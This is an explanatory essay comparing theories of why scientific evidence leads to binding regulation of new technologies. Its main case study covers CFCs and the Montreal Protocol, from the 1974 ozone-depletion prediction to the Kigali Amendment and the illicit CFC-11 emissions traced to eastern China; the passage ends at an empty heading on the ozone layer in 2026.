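# When scientific evidence leads to binding regulation of new technologies

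## What counts as evidence, as binding regulation, and as an explanation

Regulation of new technologies is the law governments use to limit the manufacture, sale or use of products whose dangers are discovered during or after their introduction. Scientists usually find the danger, but legislatures, agencies and diplomats decide whether to make a binding rule, and the time they take varies greatly. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Public health experts warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021.

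Seven cases cover this range: CFCs, leaded petrol, the sedative thalidomide, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, genetic engineering, greenhouse gases, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Comparing them requires consistent definitions of "evidence" and "binding", and explanations specific enough that they could be proved wrong.

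### Evidence and proof

Evidence of harm can be a measurement, an experiment or a prediction. Measured harm is recorded damage, such as birth defects or a thinner ozone layer. This evidence comes only after the damage has happened, and even a careful count may not establish the cause of an illness that takes twenty years to appear or has many other causes. Finding a substance in people's blood or bones establishes exposure, but not harm.

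Experimenters produce an effect under controlled conditions, in laboratory animals, in a reaction vessel or, with software, in a test environment. Somebody then has to argue that the result also applies to humans or to the stratosphere, and opponents of a rule tend to attack that inference. A model prediction is a calculation of harm that has not occurred yet or that no instrument can yet detect. It can be the earliest evidence available, but it is easy to dispute because a different reaction rate or growth assumption gives a different answer. Most controversies involve a mixture of evidence that changes over the years. With CFCs, chemists published the calculation in 1974, and the measurement of the ozone hole came in 1985.

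The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and the standard of proof determines how strong it must be. Suppose a landlord wants to keep a departing tenant's deposit because of a stain on the carpet. The burden determines whether the landlord must show that the tenant made the stain or the tenant must show that it was already there. The standard determines whether one blurred photograph is enough or the adjudicator must be nearly certain. If neither side has any evidence, the side with the burden loses, however low the standard.

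Evidence about new technologies is often lacking, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. A company can usually sell a new household gadget without prior approval, and a regulator who wants it withdrawn has to show that it is dangerous. But a company with a new medicine has to show that it is safe before selling it. Legislatures can also change how much proof is required. The US Clean Air Act, for example, lets the regulator act against pollution that may endanger public health or welfare, without proof that it has made people ill.

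### From pledge to treaty

Binding regulation is a rule of national or international law that those it applies to must obey. Much of what governments and companies announce after alarming findings is not binding. A company that makes a voluntary pledge may drop it when keeping it becomes expensive. Public bodies and professions issue guidelines that describe how careful people should behave. Ignoring them is not an offence, but a funder can make them a condition of a grant, and they then work much like law for those who take the money.

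A national rule can be a statute or a regulation that an agency issues under one, and courts can impose penalties for breaking it. It applies only within the country's borders, a limit that matters much more for a gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere than for a pill.

The weaker instrument between states is the framework convention, a binding treaty with general duties. The parties agree to cooperate, report and meet again, and leave numerical limits to later agreements. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the 1992 United Nations climate convention are examples. A treaty with fixed limits names quantities and dates, or forbids an activity outright, so that an outsider can tell whether a party has broken it. In practice, this requires verification, the means by which parties can detect a breach.

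This order ranks obligations by their precision and legal force, which need not match their results. A domestic statute with heavy fines may change more than a treaty that the main polluters never join. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), a literature review for the Brookings Institution, similarly separates a policy's adoption from its implementation because there is often a gap between the policy and the outcome. The four explanations below are mainly about adoption, rather than whether the harm then declined.

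### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty common to all such cases, which he called the dilemma of control. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but its social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, 2018). By the time people discover the unwanted consequences, so much of economic and social life involves the technology that controlling it is extremely hard.

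A harmful technology becomes harder to control later partly because other technologies come to depend on it, so replacing it means replacing them too. The difficulty is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasizes the constituencies that form around a technology and obstruct control because they have an interest in its continued use.

The dilemma applies to every new technology, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between them. But it suggests two factors that might help. A good experiment or model provides knowledge earlier, while change is still cheap. A substitute, meaning a product or process that does the same job without the harm at a price the industry can afford, makes change cheaper when it would otherwise be expensive.

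### Experts whom governments consult

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how knowledge itself could influence governments. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in it. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. They need not be natural scientists. Haas argued that, unlike interest groups, they would withdraw from the debate if the facts contradicted their beliefs.

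When officials do not understand a problem, they cannot tell where their own interests lie, so they ask specialists, whose advice shapes what the officials come to want. This influence lasts when the specialists obtain posts in ministries and international secretariats. If specialists in several countries hold the same beliefs, their governments' positions converge. Haas added that officials often turn to experts only after a crisis, and that a scientific report can itself be the crisis.

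Haas's account predicts binding rules where experts agree, have access to officials and work across borders. It predicts little where experts split into factions, because politicians then tend to decide on political grounds. Haas also conceded that the distribution of power between states limits what any such community can achieve, and that leaders sometimes consult experts only to justify a decision they have already made or to delay one. These concessions make the theory more believable but harder to refute, since one can attribute almost any failure to power. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to establish how united the experts were before looking at what the government did.

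### Policy windows and sudden events

John Kingdon's 1984 explanation gives more weight to timing and luck. He described three independent streams in politics: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political situation, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which all three meet. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that advocates often have to prepare a proposal before anyone asks for it, because attention tends to shift to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch. They add that many windows open but most close without any action being taken.

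A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a known risk on the agenda, and it can open a policy window. Kingdon used the term loosely enough to include a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed it so that researchers could study it systematically. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition, in which the event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a definable area or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which of them will have an effect. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and traced the differences in their effects partly to the make-up of the groups already active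 in the field.

On this view, law comes in bursts. It should follow soon after an event and resemble a proposal that was already in draft. Harms that build up slowly produce worsening statistics but no event in Birkland's sense. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19, which took over the agenda of Congress and the press, doesn't meet the definition, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts.

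The theory's weak point is hindsight. An analyst can easily call an event "focusing" because a law followed it, and then cite the event as the cause of the law. Signé reports a related criticism, that the framework is so flexible that it makes cases hard to compare. He also notes that a proposal can reach the agenda without being adopted. Later scholars therefore split Kingdon's window into one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it passed, where vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter more.

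### What a state stands to gain and lose

Experts and events might matter less than national interest. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, restate a theory of international environmental policy that they first published in 1994. It uses two variables: how badly the pollution damages a country (its ecological vulnerability) and how much it would cost the country to cut the pollution (its abatement cost). Their names for the resulting positions in treaty negotiations are these:

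| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict rules and draggers resist them, with the other two groups in between. A country can move from one group to another. If engineers find a cheaper way to cut the pollution, a dragger may stop resisting, and a country that hopes to sell the new equipment may start to push. New science can also change a government's view of its own vulnerability. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. The theory thus predicts a strict treaty when enough important states are pushers, or come to see themselves as pushers, and poor compliance from any dragger that signs.

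The theory's record is uneven. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that it fitted the ozone negotiations well but explained only the pushers in the case of acid rain. They also report that when Rowlands tested it on climate policy, 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. Rowlands allowed for three possible responses, so random guessing would have got about eight right. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer the theory as a first estimate of where countries will stand, which seems a fair description. It treats the state as a single actor, so it does little to explain why one ministry or company prevailed over another.

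### Concentrated industries and a diffuse public

Economists have asked who lobbies the state over regulation. Suppose a rule would cost ten firms $100 million each and spare 50 million people harm worth $40 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion. Each firm still has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write a letter over $40. Mancur Olson worked out the logic of such collective action in the 1960s. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication on competition and regulation, George Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers will organise better than scattered consumers.

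Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), went further and argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many lorries, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries. Those three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheeled lorries, but only a quarter of the variation for six-wheeled ones.

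James Q. Wilson allowed for more variety by sorting policies according to whether their costs and their benefits are concentrated or diffuse, a typology summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012). Safety rules for a new product usually have concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. Wilson called the politics of that situation "entrepreneurial" because somebody has to organise the beneficiaries, who have not organised themselves. They may not even know who they are, as with future victims of gun violence, an example from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups. The chapter criticises Wilson for treating costs and benefits as given when politics partly decides who bears or receives them, and it focuses instead on which side is organised.

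For a new technology, the prediction is that binding rules will come late, be weak, or suit the firms they regulate. Exceptions should occur when some producers stand to gain from the rule, for instance because they sell the substitute, or when politicians fear that an unorganised public will soon be angry enough to vote on the issue. Stigler thought rules that really hurt an industry were exceptional, and a later retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five weaknesses in his article. In most of the seven cases, the industry expected the rule to hurt it, so the exceptions are of more interest than the general thesis. An industry can also fund or publicise uncertainty to delay rules. This strategy, called manufactured doubt, works directly against the agreement among experts on which Haas relied.

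The four explanations overlap. A disaster can create the uncertainty that leads officials to consult experts, and a cheap substitute both lowers a state's abatement cost and divides its industry. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) explicitly links epistemic communities to Kingdon's streams. The best way to tell the explanations apart is to compare dates. If a company dropped its opposition only after it had a substitute to sell, the timing favours an explanation based on cost and interest. Kingdon's explanation fits better when a bill was in draft for years and passed within months of a disaster.

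### Why the cases include failures

An explanation of why regulation passes needs to be tested against cases where it failed as well as cases where it succeeded. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Congress ended years of deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Someone who studied only that case would conclude that disasters produce laws, but DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings also seize public attention and do not often change policy. The same test applies to other explanations. If scientists agreed before every successful treaty but agreed just as firmly before the failures, their agreement cannot by itself explain the successes.

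Research on epistemic communities has been vulnerable to this error. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) found that most of it studied only groups of scientists and relied on single case studies. Haas had asked for more demanding studies that compare one country over time, and countries with and without an active expert community.

The seven cases differ in whether binding regulation followed the evidence, how soon, and in what form. CFCs led to a treaty with fixed limits, and thalidomide led to a stricter American medicines law in 1962, within about a year of the discovery that the drug caused malformations. Leaded petrol went unregulated for half a century and was then regulated, so we can ask what changed. The 1963 treaty banned some kinds of nuclear test but left underground tests legal. American and European authorities had much the same evidence on genetic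 engineering but chose different kinds of rule. Treaties on greenhouse gases have not stopped emissions from rising, and the outcome for frontier AI is still open.

Seven cases are too few for statistics, and there are more candidate causes than cases. The cases are also not independent, because the diplomats who negotiated on climate had the ozone treaty as a model. The selection leaves out dangers that nobody noticed and most false alarms, in which early evidence pointed to a harm that never came. Leaving out most false alarms biases the comparison towards concluding that action came too late, because in six of the seven cases the argument over whether to act began with a hazard that people still take seriously or did for years.

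## Chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn and hardly react with anything. Engineers developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the world produced about 800,000 tonnes of the two most common, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, counts thousands of products in 240 sectors that have used CFCs or other ozone-depleting chemicals.

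### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. CFCs reach the stratosphere because they are so stable. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, they circulate for decades in the lower atmosphere without breaking down. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light finally splits them and frees a chlorine atom, which starts a two-step cycle:

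Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). A free oxygen atom then collides with the ClO and releases the chlorine, which can attack another ozone molecule. Because the cycle does not use up the chlorine, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound such as hydrogen chloride.

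This cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only at great heights, so chemists in the 1970s expected ozone to thin slowly over the whole planet. Over Antarctica, a faster cycle destroys ozone without free oxygen atoms. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air there, and the air becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles, the harmless chlorine compounds react with one another and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits in spring. ClO molecules then join in pairs, and sunlight breaks the pairs apart, freeing the chlorine again. The faster cycle can remove most of the ozone from a layer of air within weeks. Forecasting models before 1985 did not include the cloud reactions, so nobody had predicted an ozone hole.

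### From prediction to phase-out

In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air at sea level. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where these gases would eventually go. Their paper in *Nature* in June 1974 estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. They had no measurement of lost ozone, but both men campaigned for a ban and testified before legislators.

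American consumers began buying products without CFCs before their government acted. Switching was easy because roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and butane cans already existed. Federal agencies proposed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1977 and issued the final rules in March 1978. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) dates the ban to 1977. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, while the European Community chose a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity that its factories were far from reaching.

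In the talks that led to the Vienna Convention, each side argued for its own domestic policy: the countries with aerosol bans wanted everyone to adopt one, and the European Community wanted everyone to adopt a cap on production capacity. Neither proposal would have required much more of the side making it. They failed to agree, and the framework convention signed on 22 March 1985 set no limits. An attached resolution called for further talks on a protocol and urged states to control their emissions in the meantime.

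Less than eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their measurements from Halley, an Antarctic research station. Average October ozone there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the early 1970s to about 200. (A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) NASA's satellites had recorded the same decline, but the processing software flagged such low readings as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when Farman's paper appeared. In NASA's record, the lowest daily value of the year fell from 194 units in 1979 to 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985.

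On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol that would halve CFC production and use by the end of the century. During the same weeks, NASA aircraft were flying from southern Chile through the ozone hole. Two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, which was the best evidence yet that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists organised by NASA, reported that ozone had also declined over the northern mid-latitudes, by roughly 2 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986. At meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, governments replaced the halving with a full phase-out.

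| Date | Decision | What scientists knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1978 | US ban on CFCs in most spray cans | A calculation of future ozone loss, with no measured loss |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, without limits | A lower calculated loss; the Halley measurements were not yet in print |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: a 50 per cent cut from mid-1998 | The ozone hole was well documented, but its cause was in dispute; nobody had established losses elsewhere |
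| June 1990 | London: phase-out by 2000 | Chlorine from CFCs was the main cause of the hole; ozone had also fallen over the northern mid-latitudes |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen: phase-out by 1996 | Losses over the mid-latitudes extended into spring and summer, when people are outdoors |

The dates for 1990 and 1992 are those for industrialised countries. Developing countries had until 2010.

### Estimates that rose and fell

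The strength of regulation did not follow the size of the predicted harm. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at 1970s rates. The 1976 committee's best estimate was about 7 per cent, with a range from 2 to 20. The estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The estimates changed because laboratories kept remeasuring the speeds of the reactions involved. In 1977, for example, chemists found that nitric oxide reacts with hydroperoxyl, a radical derived from water vapour, much faster than earlier measurements had suggested, which raised the calculated ozone loss.

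The timing of CFC regulation did not simply follow the estimates of ozone loss. Those estimates peaked in 1979, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed freezing CFC production in 1980, but it shelved the idea after Ronald Reagan became president. The negotiations that produced binding limits began in earnest two years after the lowest estimate.

Models of ozone loss had assumed constant CFC emissions, but by the mid-1980s this was unrealistic. CFC use was growing again as refrigeration, foam and electronics made up for the lost aerosol market, and with steady growth the same models predicted much larger losses. In 1985 about 150 scientists from several countries produced a joint assessment for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and other agencies. Delegates could then debate policy using one set of calculations, whereas earlier each side had brought its own.

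### Whether negotiators relied on the ozone hole

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions. In 1987 scientists were still debating whether chlorine, changes in air circulation, or nitrogen compounds produced by the active sun around 1980 had caused it. An American expedition to Antarctica in 1986 had found unusual amounts of chlorine compounds, but this did not settle the matter. If the delegates had based the treaty on the hole and the circulation theory had proved right, opponents would have had good reason to reopen it. The official case therefore rested on forecasts that the ozone layer would slowly thin worldwide.

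The ozone hole probably influenced the talks. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin argued that it changed what seemed reasonable to participants, even though they had agreed to ignore it as evidence. The unexplained collapse showed that the models could badly underestimate ozone loss, which strengthened the argument for caution. Grundmann similarly writes that the image of a hole made gradual depletion seem urgent, especially because the hole was completely unexpected. He dates the change to 1986, after the satellite maps had circulated, rather than to the publication of Farman's paper.

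The ozone hole did not start the negotiations, because the Vienna conference had already called for them in March 1985. But in late 1986 the United States opened by proposing a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, far more than the aerosol ban it had wanted two years earlier. The hole is one plausible cause of that change, along with the joint assessment and the growth in CFC use. It roughly fits Kingdon's idea of a focusing event, since it drew attention to a risk that experts had already described and officials had proposals to address.

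### The parts of the treaty

The protocol controlled five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Each industrialised country had to return its CFC consumption to the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below it from mid-1998. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so that officials could calculate it from the records of a few factories and customs offices. It set a separate limit on production. It also weighted each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, which let a country cut whichever uses were cheapest to replace as long as the weighted total fell.

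The Montreal Protocol was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This threshold kept early ratifiers from having to make cuts while most of their competitors stayed outside the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol required parties to stop importing the controlled substances from countries outside the treaty within a year of its entry into force, and later to stop exporting to them. It also provided for later restrictions on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside to produce CFCs cheaply would lose most of its export market, and one with no CFC factories would lose its suppliers.

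Developing countries with very low consumption per person received an extra ten years to comply. China and India considered this inadequate because the replacements would be expensive and Western companies would own the patents. They joined only after the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay the extra cost of switching. By 2018, according to Birmpili, the fund had contributed more than $3.8 billion.

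Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Most members of the technology panel are engineers, many of them from the industries that use the chemicals. They can tell delegates which uses of CFCs companies can replace and by when.

To control a new chemical, the parties to the Montreal Protocol must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a simpler procedure, called an adjustment. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can adopt an adjustment, which binds every party without further ratification. This is unusual in international law, where states can normally refuse any new obligation. The adjustment procedure allowed the parties to accept a modest first treaty and strengthen it as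 evidence and substitutes became available. They have since extended the controls to nearly 100 substances.

Under the treaty's compliance procedure, each party reports its own figures, and a committee works out a plan with any country that misses its targets. Birmpili considers this emphasis on help over punishment one reason for the protocol's success.

### DuPont from 1974 to 1988

An agreement required only a few companies to change their minds. Grundmann quotes the political scientist Robert Falkner, who observed that five firms in four countries dominated world production of CFCs: DuPont and Allied Chemical in the United States, Hoechst in Germany, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. DuPont was the largest, with about half of the American market and a quarter of the world's, but CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales, so it could survive without them.

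DuPont first responded to Molina and Rowland by calling their theory unproven. It also promised, in testimony to Congress and in newspaper advertisements in 1975, to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. In the same period it began spending a few million dollars a year on a search for substitutes. It found promising compounds, including HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, but they would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that price while CFCs remained legal. In 1980 DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of producers and users that opposed the EPA's proposed freeze. DuPont largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1981, after the new administration had removed the prospect of further rules.

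In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, announced that it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont soon endorsed international controls. No conclusive evidence of harm from CFCs had appeared by then, but the legal situation in the United States had changed. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had required the EPA to apply its endangerment standard, a test of possible danger, to damage to the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency in 1984 for failing to do so, and the settlement committed the EPA to a decision in 1987, which it could base on a forecast. American producers therefore faced the possibility of strict rules at home that would not apply to European competitors such as ICI and Hoechst.

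US producers had lost much of their domestic market to the spray-can ban, while European firms continued to sell CFCs for aerosols. Grundmann reports that American industry complained of this unfair advantage and wanted the same rules for everyone. In his account, this may explain why US producers reconsidered their position from 1986 while European producers, who had access to the same science, continued to resist and to cite scientific uncertainty.

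In 1986 DuPont supported limits on CFCs but not their abolition. Three senators later asked the company to honour its 1975 promise, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told them that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and a DuPont scientist had taken part in its work. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out all CFC production.

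Some economists and business historians attribute this decision to profit. A treaty that halved CFC production would leave cheap CFCs on the market to compete with the new compounds, but a complete ban would force customers to buy the substitutes, in which DuPont had a lead. The company had revived its research and increased the budget several times over between 1986 and 1988. But it already had this commercial motive on 4 March, when Heckert refused. Over the next twenty days, the evidence changed but nothing about the substitutes did. The simplest reading is that the threat of American regulation led DuPont to accept limits in 1986 and that new measurements led it to accept a phase-out in 1988, which it could do because it expected to have substitutes to sell.

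### Why governments agreed

Peter Haas applied his theory of epistemic communities to the ozone case in an article on the banning of CFCs, also published in 1992. He described a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in the EPA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme who believed the theory of ozone depletion and wanted early action. They used their posts to shape the American position, and the United States then pressed other countries. Benedick, whom Haas counted as a member of this network, also gave science a leading role but stressed the work of diplomats. He credited Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed the UN Environment Programme, with pushing governments towards a compromise in small private meetings.

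Litfin objects that the science of 1987 was compatible with several policies. Europeans and Americans accepted the same assessment but drew opposite conclusions. In her view, the outcome depended on how intermediaries, especially at the EPA, presented the findings. They emphasized the amount of chlorine accumulating in the atmosphere, which was much less controversial than the resulting loss of ozone. They could then say that merely holding CFC concentrations steady would require a cut of about 85 per cent. No scientific assessment had recommended the treaty's figure of 50 per cent, which came from bargaining between the American demand for near-elimination and the European offer of a freeze and perhaps a small cut.

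Grundmann rejects the idea that science drove the Montreal Protocol. He points out that the Ozone Trends Panel, perhaps the most important source on long-term depletion, reported only after the agreement, and that its members agreed that global ozone had declined but not on all the causes. He puts more weight on the American spray-can ban and the small number of CFC producers. He also argues that substitutes were becoming available at low cost. Birmpili, however, recalls that in the 1980s alternatives either did not exist or seemed too expensive, and that the protocol gave companies the signal to invest in them.

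The availability of alternatives to chlorofluorocarbons depended on the use. Spray-can makers had cheap alternatives in 1974, but refrigerator makers had none they could buy in 1987. Electronics companies believed they had none either until January 1988, four months after the protocol was signed, when AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced a circuit-board cleaner based on a citrus extract. Governments thus accepted a 50 per cent cut when they could see how to achieve part of it, and the treaty created a market for the alternatives needed to achieve the rest.

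In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett examined why countries did not cheat or stay outside the treaty. He argued that each country would normally prefer to let others protect the ozone layer, but that the treaty's design removed this temptation. The trade restrictions made staying outside expensive once most large economies had joined. The threat to impose them was believable because members benefited from keeping production from moving to non-members. The fund compensated poorer countries, which would otherwise have lost by joining. South Korea, a growing exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992 after its government became concerned about the trade rules. Parties never had to impose the restrictions on any major economy, which is what Barrett's theory predicts, though it also makes the theory difficult to test.

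James Murdoch and Todd Sandler suggested that the Montreal Protocol largely recorded what its members were going to do anyway. Their 1997 article in the *Journal of Public Economics* examined how much countries reduced their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty required any cut. Many had already gone well beyond its first targets, and richer countries tended to cut more, as one would expect if each government had acted in its own interest without an agreement. The EPA's figures suggest the same for the United States. The agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits in the trillions, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, and found that even acting alone would be worthwhile. Cass Sunstein later used this calculation to compare Montreal with the Kyoto climate treaty.

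Applying Murdoch and Sandler's result to the whole history has two problems. Some of the cuts came after September 1987, when companies already knew what the treaty would require, so the treaty may have caused them. And the first cuts were the cheapest, because many countries still had aerosol uses to eliminate. Murdoch and Sandler say little about the full phase-out or about China and India, where consumption was rising and the benefits of action seemed smaller. Barrett's account is stronger for this later period. It also shows that Grundmann's remark that developing countries played no part in the ozone treaty is roughly true of the bargaining in 1987 but not of the London meeting in 1990.

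Haas's explanation fits events after Montreal better than those before it. Between 1985 and 1987 the scientific consensus still left room for disagreement over policy, and one can predict a state's position fairly well from the interests of its chemical firms. This is consistent with Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's finding that their theory of national interest fitted the ozone talks. After the aircraft measurements and the Trends Panel, states' positions converged quickly. In March 1989 the European Community, which had resisted a 50 per cent cut less than two years earlier, agreed to eliminate CFCs by the end of the century. European companies were working on substitutes by then, but they were behind DuPont and had less to gain from moving quickly, so commercial advantage alone explains the European reversal poorly.

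### The Kigali Amendment

Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as DuPont's HFC-134a. They contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed that the parties control HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, even though these gases were outside the treaty's original purpose. The parties agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

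The amendment requires countries to reduce their use of 19 HFCs but not to eliminate them. Birmpili describes its three timetables. Most industrialised countries began with a 10 per cent cut in 2019 and must reach a cut of 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A third group must freeze consumption in 2028 and cut it by 85 per cent by 2047. By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified the amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 scientific assessment estimated the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

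The politics of the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, partly resembled those of CFC regulation. Honeywell and Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, supported the amendment and had a newer generation of refrigerants to sell. The evidence was different because nobody discovered a new effect of HFCs comparable to the ozone hole. Their warming effect was already well known, and supporters mainly had to show how much warming a phase-down would prevent.

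Funding is now a difficulty. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). At their November 2026 meeting, the parties agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is 28 per cent less than the $965 million they provided for the previous three years.

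### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010, when the worldwide phase-out was complete. Its concentration in the air should therefore have fallen a little faster each year, as less of the gas remained to leak from old foam and refrigerators. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Their calculations implied that emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter.

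"An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11", published in Nature in 2018, examined whether demolition of old buildings or a change in air circulation could explain the rise, but neither accounted for all of it. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which placed the new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose together with other industrial gases in air arriving from Asia. The evidence pointed to eastern Asia but did not identify a country.

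The Environmental Investigation Agency then sent investigators to speak to foam manufacturers in China. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. A year after Montzka's paper, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced the emissions using atmospheric measurements. Monitoring stations on the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, had recorded brief spikes of CFC-11. The team used weather models to work out where the air in each spike had come from, then calculated which distribution of sources best matched all the readings. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest may have come from other parts of China or regions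 that no station covers.

The Chinese government inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of their owners. By 2019 global emissions had returned almost to their earlier level, and the scientific assessment published in January 2023 found that the ozone layer was again on course to recover, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023).

The treaty has no international inspectors and relies on governments to report on their own compliance. The parties learned of the breach because scientists had been measuring the atmosphere for decades in nationally funded research, and because two stations happened to be downwind. If the factories had been in a region without monitoring, the world would have known that someone was breaking the rules but probably not who. Similar doubts now apply to HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. KT Press reports a gap between the emissions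 countries declare and those implied by atmospheric measurements.

### The ozone layer in 2026

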